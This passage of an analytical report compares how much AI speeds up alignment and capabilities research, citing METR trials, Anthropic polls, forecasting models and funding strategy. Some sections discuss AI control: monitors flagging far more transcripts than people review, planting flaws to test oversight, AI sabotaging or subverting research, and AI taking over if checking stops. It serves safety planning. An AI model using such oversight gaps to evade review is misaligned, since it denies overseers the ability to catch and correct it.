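Amdahl's law gives the 33%, which is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to more code changes. The 50% is too high because it values each of the four extra code changes at the hour it would have taken without AI, and the engineer had not thought them worth an hour. In METR's other example, AI cuts a five-hour code change to one hour, and the three figures are further apart, at 67%, 124% and 200%.

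METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people do only because AI has made it easy. Even useful tasks can inflate estimates of time saved. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes helped, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have made them without Claude.

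METR (2026) studied transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January and estimated that AI had made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It treated those figures as a rough upper limit on how much more productive the staff had become.

### What workers report and what a trial can measure

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more valuable. The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value, the median answers to three differently worded questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of those questions, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

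METR did not report a separate result for alignment researchers. The closest group may be its own staff, who evaluate AI systems. They reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects their estimates were more realistic because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in its earlier research, though they may also do different kinds of work.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is far from random. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

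In an earlier randomised trial, which METR ran in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they were allowed to use AI, yet they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to be wary of surveys.

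METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, at least not for the $50 an hour that METR paid. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is redesigning the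 trial.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true productivity gain is smaller than either figure.

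Lines of code are a poor measure of research, partly because researchers do much besides coding. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. AI also makes code easier to write, which encourages people to build things they hardly need, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another.

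Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless tried to work out what eight times as much code implies. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps with nothing else, the simplest version of Kwa's model gives

gain in a researcher's output = 8^β

With β at one half, researchers produce 2.8 times as much. This hardly depends on σ, which here measures how easily code can replace a researcher's other work. The gain rises only from 2.75 to 2.91 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. If σ is low, extra code is worth little, so researchers would write eight times as much code only if it had become extremely quick to produce, which would also leave them much more time for other work.

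Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines as a person would for the same job, the gain is about twofold. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree. In the model, researchers divide their time sensibly, but in practice some may write more code because doing it with AI is fun.

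The result depends heavily on β. For an alignment theorist who used to spend a tenth of their time coding (β = 0.1), producing eight times as much code would raise research output by only 23%.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) contains a widely used estimate of how much AI was helping engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of April. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that without AI, engineers would have had to work 1.6 times as fast to be equally well off. He thought that if people instead estimated how much longer their current work would take without AI, the answer might be 3 to 20 times.

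Greenblatt estimated the speed-up in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

A later post, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, turns this reasoning into a formula. If AI helps as much as making all staff L times as fast, and compute for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve L^0.55 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so

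speed-up in AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

| Gain for staff (L) | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up in AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's estimate with Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll, taken literally) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The forecasting group AI Futures Project cites another estimate by Greenblatt, in which L is 1.7. That would still make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

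The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Greenblatt finds values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold gain for staff could therefore make AI progress anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic is much more sceptical, and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If the observed gain is fourfold, L would have to be 40, which implies an exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts this and suggests the poll may mostly have captured a general impression.

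Newer models had not changed Anthropic's official assessment by the autumn. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and in September it described Claude Fable 5.1's effect on its research as in line with current trends.

The exponent on labour may be higher for alignment research, because much of the work needs little compute. But the formula also assumes that the extra research is sound, and alignment researchers often have no reliable way to check whether it is.

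### Whether AI research can speed itself up

A fixed uplift speeds up research once. But better AI could make research faster, which would lead to even better AI sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps getting faster without more people or chips. They estimated how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for that to happen. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7.

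Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. That suggests that after algorithms improve by 1%, a company needs about 1% more research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. That 1% improvement raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the process to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort, so a whole point must add at least about 15% (1% ÷ 0.065).

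Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll to estimate how much each point has actually added. They assumed that AI gave engineers no gain in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, so each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% a point, the total gain would have been more than ninefold.

They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added only about 4%. The poll also measured people's productivity, and total research effort rises by less because it depends on compute too. The estimate is weaker still because the staff were rating Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

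But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing. Suppose the gain reached only 1.3 over the first eight points, then rose to 4 over the last eight. Each recent point would have added 15%, enough to reach the threshold. If the gain ended at 2 instead, each recent point would have added about 5.5%. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more useful to the company, but the figure measures compute use rather than research results.

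*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how research could keep accelerating even if people must always do some of the work. Under Amdahl's law, the share of tasks that only people can do limits the speedup, but better models can keep reducing that share. In Tadepalli's model, research accelerates without end if the share falls fast enough and the amount of research AI does per chip rises fast enough.

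This kind of acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations that used estimates based on recent trends. The largest uncertainty is how quickly AI becomes more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments need, so a shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent the acceleration.

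## Whether alignment research or capabilities research gains more from AI

The agents that speed up alignment research also help companies build more powerful models. Suppose that, at today's pace, a safety method would be ready two years after the first model that needs it. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the method will be only about ten weeks late, but models will improve as much in those ten weeks as they would have in two years at today's pace. The method arrives in time only if alignment research speeds up by more than capabilities research does.

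Nobody knows whether AI will become much help with alignment before it becomes dangerous. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* calls plans that rely on AI to do alignment research scary for this reason.

Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally could also leave society worse off. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that governments and other institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that AI may not make them any faster.

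### A forecast for ten research areas

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner tried to predict the order in which ten research areas would become ten times as fast. In one scenario, capabilities research reaches that speed in 2030, but alignment research doesn't get large speed-ups until 2032 because it needs new insights and has few clear tests. In the other, AI solves key safety problems in 2030, while capabilities research has to wait for much more compute.

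His five safety areas are interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check), AI control (preventing harm even if the AI is misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The five capabilities areas are pre-training (the first and largest stage of a model's training), post-training, data generation, agent scaffolding and efficiency.

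Wehner gave each area a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI could speed up more easily. He skimmed papers and AI-written reports on each area, then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their scores too. His own judgement counted for five eighths of the result and theirs for the rest. Averaging his scores over the five areas on each side gives these figures:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
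|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, quick feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Needs labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Needs engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Papers and code for AI to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

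An area's overall score is the sum of its seven scores, each multiplied by its weight, divided by the total weight of 8.6. For alignment theory, with the factors in the same order, this is

(2.5 × 1.38 + 2.5 × 10 + 1.5 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 2.12 + 0.5 × 1.88 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) / 8.6 = 34.76 / 8.6 = 4.04

That was the lowest score of the ten, and 25 of the 34.76 points came from needing almost no compute. Agent scaffolding scored highest, at 7.35. The two sides overlapped somewhat, as interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities all scored higher than pre-training, which got 5.37 because it needs so much compute. Wehner concluded that most areas of capabilities research would become ten times as fast before safety research did.

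### How far to trust the forecast

The scores are judgements from a forecast that Wehner spent about a week on and describes as highly uncertain. A score doesn't correspond to any particular speed or date, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean a delay of a few months or several years. But recalculating the averages under other assumptions shows which judgements matter most.

| Version of the model | Safety | Capabilities |
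|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| Without the feedback factor | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Without the compute factor | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Without the scheming factor | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| All seven factors weighted equally | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The forecast depends mostly on the belief that safety research has worse feedback. Without that factor, the averages for safety and capabilities research are nearly equal. Safety's one large advantage is that it needs less compute, and leaving out compute instead more than doubles the gap.

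Adding the scores, as Wehner does, also assumes that a strength in one factor can make up for a weakness in another. But a theorist who can't tell a good result from a bad one gains little from not needing chips. Using a geometric mean instead, which gives more weight to very low scores, cuts alignment theory's score to 2.7.

Wehner wants researchers to improve feedback by making more safety problems scorable, for example by training models to misbehave so that others can test ways of detecting it. In his model, though, better feedback alone would close the gap only if it raised safety's average for feedback from 3.4 to 7.7, slightly above that of capabilities. One critic of plans to automate alignment doubts that any amount of effort can remove the difference. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity AI helps to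 produce. People have to judge alignment themselves and may judge it wrongly, and some of the most direct tests are unsafe to run.

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, expects feedback on capabilities to get worse, because once AI can do most tasks that take a week, it will take a long time to test whether a new version is better by giving it harder tasks. Companies will have to speed up those tests or find quicker substitutes. Shah makes exceptions for efficiency research, which keeps a model's abilities the same, and pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. He thinks many tests used in safety research are shorter, because researchers could never let an AI grow powerful enough to take over and then watch what it does.

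If feedback in the other three capabilities areas became as poor as safety's average, capabilities would still lead by 5.8 to 5.2. Safety tests may get longer too if some serious failures appear only when agents work for days.

A reader of the forecast objected that capabilities research may also depend on taste and creativity. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a new idea, not just better engineering. All five of Wehner's capabilities areas are ways of improving current language models, and he agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if advanced AI came from another approach.

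The choice of safety areas also matters, because none of the five covers training known failures such as deception or sycophancy out of a model, the work Anthropic's agents have done best. Wehner counts post-training as capabilities research, although developers also use it to make models safer. Known failures have benchmarks, so adding this work as a sixth area would probably have raised safety's average for feedback.

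AI has improved quickly at similar tasks in capabilities research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In both fields, AI has done best on problems that a computer can score, and capabilities research has more of them.

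### Why alignment could gain more

When AI makes labour plentiful but compute stays scarce, the field that needs less compute gains more. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while compute for experiments stays the same. If the speed of capabilities research is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55, the exponent Ryan Greenblatt uses for AI research, it becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If alignment research depends less on compute and has an exponent of 0.8, it becomes about 6.3 times as fast. The 0.8 is invented, and published estimates of σ vary too much to provide a better figure.

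Poor feedback could cancel this advantage. If 44% of the alignment results were wrong and all of the capabilities results were right, the two fields would make useful progress at the same speed. The loss would be larger if other researchers built on the wrong results before anyone noticed.

Alignment theory could gain the most because it needs hardly any experiments. In Wehner's model, its overall score would rise from 4.04 to 5.8 if computer-checked proofs gave theorists feedback as good as developers of agent scaffolding get. That gain would apply only to questions that people can state precisely enough to prove.

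Even a small share of a company's AI labour could amount to a lot of alignment research. One participant in an online discussion imagined a company whose AI systems do 3 million years of human work each year, each working 50 times as fast as a person. If a fifth of that work went to alignment, two months would provide about as much as 10,000 top experts could do in eight years. The participant thought that would probably be enough unless alignment is very hard or AI improves extremely fast.

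Capabilities research shows little sign of stalling so far. Kwa noted that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it put the overall gain to its research from AI "well short of" a doubling. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

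METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical and notes that Anthropic withheld evidence. Tadepalli's estimate is also lower, at less than half. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic may have avoided a bottleneck by buying more chips, and its experience offers little evidence of what would happen if chips ran short.

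METR's figure covers only capabilities, and nobody seems to have published a similar one for alignment research. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, alignment research must also move twice as fast to avoid falling further behind.

### How automation changes the safety tax

The consequences of alignment research falling behind depend on how much safety work more powerful models need. Owen Cotton-Barratt calls this need a "safety tax", the required spending on safety as a share of spending on capabilities. With a 10% tax, a developer has to spend $10 on safety for every $100 it spends on capabilities.

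The tax can change as a technology advances. Some problems, such as correcting errors in digital messages, can be solved once and the solution then applied with little extra work. Others, such as computer security, need more work with every advance. The tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. It is hard to estimate for AI because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

AI differs from most technologies because it can do some of the research itself. Better solar panels don't help anyone study how to make solar panels safe, but better AI can help with both safety and capabilities research. As an invented example, suppose the next generation of models requires $100 million of capabilities research and $20 million of safety research, which is a tax of 20%. If AI lets each dollar of capabilities research achieve c times as much, and each dollar of safety research s times as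 much, the tax becomes

20% × c / s

If c is 10 and s is 4, the company needs to spend $10 million on capabilities and $5 million on safety, so the tax rises to 50%. Safety is much cheaper than before, but skipping it now saves the company a third of its total costs, up from a sixth. If c is 4 and s is 10, the tax falls to 8%.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Less capable systems have few ways to threaten humanity's survival, because they would struggle to build up power of their own or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. By the time AI is far more capable, researchers will probably have worked out general methods for making it safe.

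The middle period is also when automation could favour one field most strongly. AI might then be superhuman at capabilities research but still poor at safety research, which has fewer simple metrics and may require philosophical judgement. Before that period, the pace of human work limits how far one field can get ahead of another. After it, AI could probably automate every field, and each field's progress would depend on how much compute people gave it.

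Cotton-Barratt thinks AI will eventually need such metrics less, because a system that understands a field deeply can judge the work itself. Someone who replied was less hopeful, and gave only a 30% to 40% chance that a superintelligence would have adequate philosophical judgement without a special effort by its developers. If that is right, the tax could stay high for longer.

Wehner suggests that companies could favour safety by using each new model only for safety research in its first month. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* incentives that, once automation passed some threshold, would encourage companies to move resources from capabilities research to safety or to spreading the use of existing AI.

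Limiting one kind of capabilities research may not be enough to help safety research. In August, OpenAI let researchers run its Astra model only in more secure environments, after signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted to other models, which replaced about 85% of the lost use. A rule meant to help safety research would therefore have to specify where the freed compute should go.

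### Measuring whether safety keeps pace

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Five of them could help compare safety with capabilities.

| Measure | How to compare the two fields | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Test safety and capabilities tasks separately | Many scores, but on tasks too different to compare |
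| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Run similar trials in both fields | METR's trials with software developers |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Ask safety and capabilities teams separately | Anthropic's median of fourfold, for all research teams together |
| Number and performance of researchers | Report each team separately | Outside estimates of safety headcounts |
| How companies divide their compute | Report safety as its own category | Anthropic's estimate that safety got 6% in one July week |

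Another five cover the general pace and extent of automation. They are the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, compute's share of research spending, how researchers spend their time, the role of AI in major decisions, and which actions AI may take without approval. The remaining four track problems: misbehaviour in tests, failures to catch an AI instructed to sabotage research, defects in AI-made work, and real attempts by AI to subvert research.

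Staff surveys would be the easiest way to start comparing how much AI helps the two fields. Researchers are poor judges of this, but if safety and capabilities staff overestimate the gain by the same proportion, the ratio between their answers will still be right. The comparison would mislead if safety researchers overestimated more because they find it harder to tell good results from bad ones.

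OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, its research staff were using AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had much more compute by then. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

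None of these figures separates safety research from capabilities research. OpenAI says it can't assume that safety will keep pace, and it wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold some of the most useful data, since a breakdown of their compute use would reveal their research strategy to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest giving such figures to governments in confidence or publishing only industry-wide totals.

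Even complete figures could give little warning before progress accelerates, because most of the proposed measures record automation that has already happened. AI could do nearly all of a company's research while the need for people to choose its direction still limited progress. If AI then took over that last task, the measures would hardly change, but progress could speed up dramatically.

OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into categories such as design, coding and analysis. Labelling the same work as safety or capabilities would show how much AI labour each field gets. Finding out which field benefits more would also require checking the results.

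## How large an uplift would change strategy

Funders and governments have to choose a strategy before anyone has measured how much AI speeds up each field. But they can work out in advance which sizes of uplift would change their decisions. Let A be the years of alignment work that remain at today's pace, and T the years until dangerous systems arrive at today's pace. AI makes alignment research a times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast. Let d be a delay, in years, that AI does not shorten, such as an outside review, a negotiation or a test that has to run for months. Alignment is ready in time if

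A/a + d ≤ T/c

This formula is an illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are invented. It treats each uplift as constant, although real uplifts will probably grow.

Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work, dangerous systems are five years away and d is zero. Alignment research then has to speed up at least four times as much as capabilities research. Speeding up both fields equally never makes alignment ready in time, because it shortens both timelines by the same factor.

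Now suppose alignment needs only four years of work and d is half a year. Without help from AI, alignment is ready with six months to spare.

| Uplift to both fields | Alignment is ready after | Dangerous systems arrive after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today's pace) | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 100 | 0.54 years (about 6 months) | 0.05 years (18 days) |

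In this example, AI helps both fields equally but still makes alignment late, because the half-year delay doesn't shrink. This happens at any shared uplift above (T − A)/d, which is 2 here. At a tenfold uplift, the delay alone takes up all the available time. The serial work that Soares describes would have the same effect unless AI could also do each step faster.

The two uplifts may not be independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that companies can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research, so poor alignment could slow capabilities. This effect depends on companies noticing alignment failures, and so far it looks weak. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies are giving AI agents a growing share of their research although they can't guarantee that the agents are aligned.

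### How close the larger uplifts are

Capabilities research may already be close to a twofold uplift. Pistillo and colleagues cite METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably contributing. Soon after GPT-5 came out in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, about a larger acceleration. They asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

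The two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%, when they imagined AI outperforming people on month-long, open-ended research projects. Better scores on day-long tasks hardly changed their forecasts, so a funder who wants early warning of a large uplift should watch results on long projects. The probabilities are now out of date because an acceleration that is already about twofold makes a threefold one more plausible, although the two figures measure progress differently.

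More data may not settle the matter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people who expect AI progress to accelerate and people who expect it to level off make different assumptions about how research works, so they can interpret the same evidence differently. The ratio of a to c is even less certain because most existing data come from capability benchmarks. Chan and colleagues warn that these benchmarks may not show whether automation helps safety less than capabilities.

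### Training newcomers and buying AI labour

If a newcomer takes four years to become an experienced researcher, and dangerous systems are five years away at today's pace (T = 5), someone who starts now will be ready in time only if the uplift c stays at or below 1.25. A twofold uplift would leave two and a half years. A funder who thinks T is 20 years could justify long training until c reaches 5. Shorter training, such as a few months spent teaching an experienced engineer to direct alignment agents, makes sense at higher values of c.

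So even a funder who thinks experienced researchers are the scarcest input should switch early from juniors to people with experience in other fields. Funders who think feedback or compute is the main constraint already had little reason to train more juniors. Those who want new ideas need people who can spend years on a hard problem, and a large uplift would leave too little time for that. Africa, who wanted money to go to researchers with good judgement, thought in March that AI was unlikely to replace that judgement within 18 months, but he advised funders to watch for sudden gains in reasoning that could prove him wrong.

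Spending on AI labour should rise as AI improves. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving and now at METR, discussed this in October 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. More than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money was paying people's salaries. Cotra thought AI might do better than most of those people within a few years, and that the money should then mostly buy AI labour. She suggested tracking this spending separately, to see whether it keeps up with what AI can do, and moving grants towards fields such as mathematics if AI becomes especially good at them.

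Money may not be enough, though. A company with a large lead could keep its best models to itself, or charge outsiders a high price because it wants the same chips for its own research. Cotra suggests that funders guard against high prices by owning shares in companies such as Nvidia, or by owning chips and renting them out until they need them. Chips are of limited use without a good model to run on them, so a funder would also need agreements with AI companies.

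What a funder should pay for depends on which input is scarcest as well as on the size of the uplift.

| Scarcest input | Best purchase at about 2 times | Best purchase at about 10 times | What must exist before 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researchers | Recruits with experience in other fields | AI agents for the senior people already in the field | People ready to make the few decisions that AI may not |
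| Good ideas | Long projects by strong theorists | AI labour for problems that people have stated well | Precise problems whose solutions would make AI safer |
| Reliable feedback | New, independent kinds of test | Trials of whether reviewers catch AI mistakes | Checks that work on models far stronger than today's |
| Compute and access | Chips, and permission to study frontier models | Experiments on frontier models | Access that companies can't withdraw |

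The last column lists no purchases because, in the example, a hundredfold uplift leaves only 18 days before dangerous systems arrive. The table also shows that a wrong diagnosis does more harm as uplift grows. If AI labour can't replace experiments, a funder who spends everything on agents at tenfold uplift will make little progress and have no time to try something else.

### Evaluations that wear out faster

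Chen and colleagues note that people have to choose new benchmark items for each model, because test problems become too easy as models improve. A benchmark that stays useful for a year at today's pace would last six months at a twofold uplift, about five weeks at tenfold and less than four days at hundredfold. People could still replace tests by hand at twofold, but by tenfold AI would have to do most of the replacing.

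*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes two ways of using AI. In "pipeline automation", people design a process and AI carries it out. For example, once people have designed a way to stage dilemmas, agents can write new ones for each new model. In "research automation", AI also comes up with the ideas. The post argues that many safety pipelines were ready to automate when it was written, but is much more sceptical about research automation with the AI of the time. Building pipelines when the uplift is twofold prepares for a tenfold uplift, when there would be no time to design them.

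Those who think feedback is scarcest have the strongest reason to fund this at every level of uplift. If compute is scarcer, the most valuable evaluations are small tests that predict results on large models. If experienced researchers are scarcer, better tests reduce the time they spend checking results. Those who think ideas are scarcest would expect the least benefit, because a pipeline can produce new versions of a known test but won't reveal that researchers are testing for the wrong thing.

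### How much slowing down would help

At a tenfold uplift to alignment, the work in the example takes 0.9 years. It is ready in time if capabilities research runs at no more than 5.6 times today's pace (5/0.9). Companies would have to give up a little under half of their speed-up, but they wouldn't have to stop. How much they would have to give up depends on what constrains alignment research.

| What holds alignment back | Assumption | Highest c at which alignment is ready |
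|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | A = 4, a = 10 | 5.6 |
| Too few experienced people to direct the agents | a = 3 | 2.7 |
| Missing ideas, so that much more work remains | A = 20, a = 10 | 2.0 |
| Poor feedback, so that half the results are wrong | a = 5 | 3.8 |
| Compute, which a slowdown would free for alignment | a rises to 20 | 7.1 |

Even with a hundredfold uplift to alignment research, c can be no higher than about 9. The half-year delay takes up almost all the time that alignment needs, so speeding up the research further would hardly help. Companies would have to run capabilities research at less than a tenth of the speed they could reach.

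In the example, alignment is finished just in time at a twofold uplift, so no slowdown is needed. But a slowdown takes a long time to arrange, and governments that start negotiating only at a tenfold uplift may finish too late. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare. According to IFP, their letter called for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A government can build that capacity before deciding whether to use it.

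### Handing research to AI

By Amdahl's law, people can keep at most half of the original work at a twofold uplift, a tenth at tenfold and a hundredth at hundredfold. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies the law to an AI that is supposed to do 1,000 years of research in a week, to which people could contribute at most one week of work. A laboratory therefore has to hand over almost all of the work to AI to reach a very large uplift, and can't wait until afterwards to decide how much to hand over.

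Carlsmith defines hand-off as the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that AI's alignment research is safe and good. This goes further than having AI that does the research as well as the best human experts. People could let an expert-level AI continue without waiting for approval, check its work as it appears, and step in only when they find a problem. That would avoid some of the delay, as long as they find problems soon enough.

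Companies have already gone far in handing AI research over to AI. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, divide this handover into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. People still set the broad direction of research and decide when to release a model. But Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect AI to develop its own successors without people in 2027 or 2028.

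Companies have a strong reason to continue. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without the waiting, a session could finish five times as fast. Human review is also too slow for emergencies. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the review would take almost two years.

At a twofold uplift, people can delegate most experiments to agents and still review the important results themselves. At tenfold, AI has to do much of the reviewing, and a laboratory should first find out how often serious mistakes get through. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake weapons onto their X-ray images. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes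 a plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them. Its author now thinks the proposed experiments mostly wouldn't work as designed, but a similar approach might.

Someone who thinks experienced researchers are scarce will want to hand work to AI agents early, so that those researchers can focus on decisions. Someone who worries about feedback will want to wait, since AI-made research could lead to a misleading safety assessment. If ideas are scarce, agents can safely take over routine experiments, but letting them set the direction could commit the field to the wrong concepts faster. If compute is scarce, chip allocation is the decision to guard most closely, because agents that controlled it could leave safety researchers without enough compute for experiments.

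### Doing most of the work in a critical period

AI companies' safety plans already depend on a large uplift. As Cotra describes the approach, a company notices that its AI is starting to automate AI research. At that point, AI might be about 12 months from becoming uncontrollably powerful if nobody intervened. During this "crunch time", the company would move much of its AI labour from building stronger models to alignment and to defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Each generation of AI would help people align and control the next. Because the AI would be good at AI research by then, people could also use it to train models for work that AI still does poorly, such as moral philosophy.

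The plan needs at least six months in which AI is very useful for safety but not yet too dangerous, and people have to notice when that period begins. AI could instead become brilliant at improving AI but remain poor at everything else. Cotra thinks this is less of a problem for much of technical safety research than for policy or negotiation, because that research resembles ordinary machine-learning work. People also have to get honest work out of AI that they don't fully trust. Checking everything slows research down, but people who stop checking may give the AI enough power to take over.

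Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't move enough labour to safety. A company might have AI equal to 100,000 very capable people and assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. In a summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours (2026) notes that no company has said what fraction it would redirect. Outsiders also can't easily check how much goes to safety. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to verify how much compute went to safety, but that part was dropped midway. Cotra would like companies to increase safety's share gradually, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes.

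Carlsmith adds that a company could have AI as good as the best alignment researchers and still fail, because it ran out of time or gave the work too little compute and staff. He therefore considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if automated research works. Cotra would rather the transition took 10 or 20 years than one. She would prefer companies to advance slowly throughout, because a long pause followed by a sudden jump would leave people less time to adjust to each new level of AI.

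Some preparations can't wait for the critical period. Stockpiles of protective equipment take years to build, and so does political support for a treaty.

### Whether institutions can keep up

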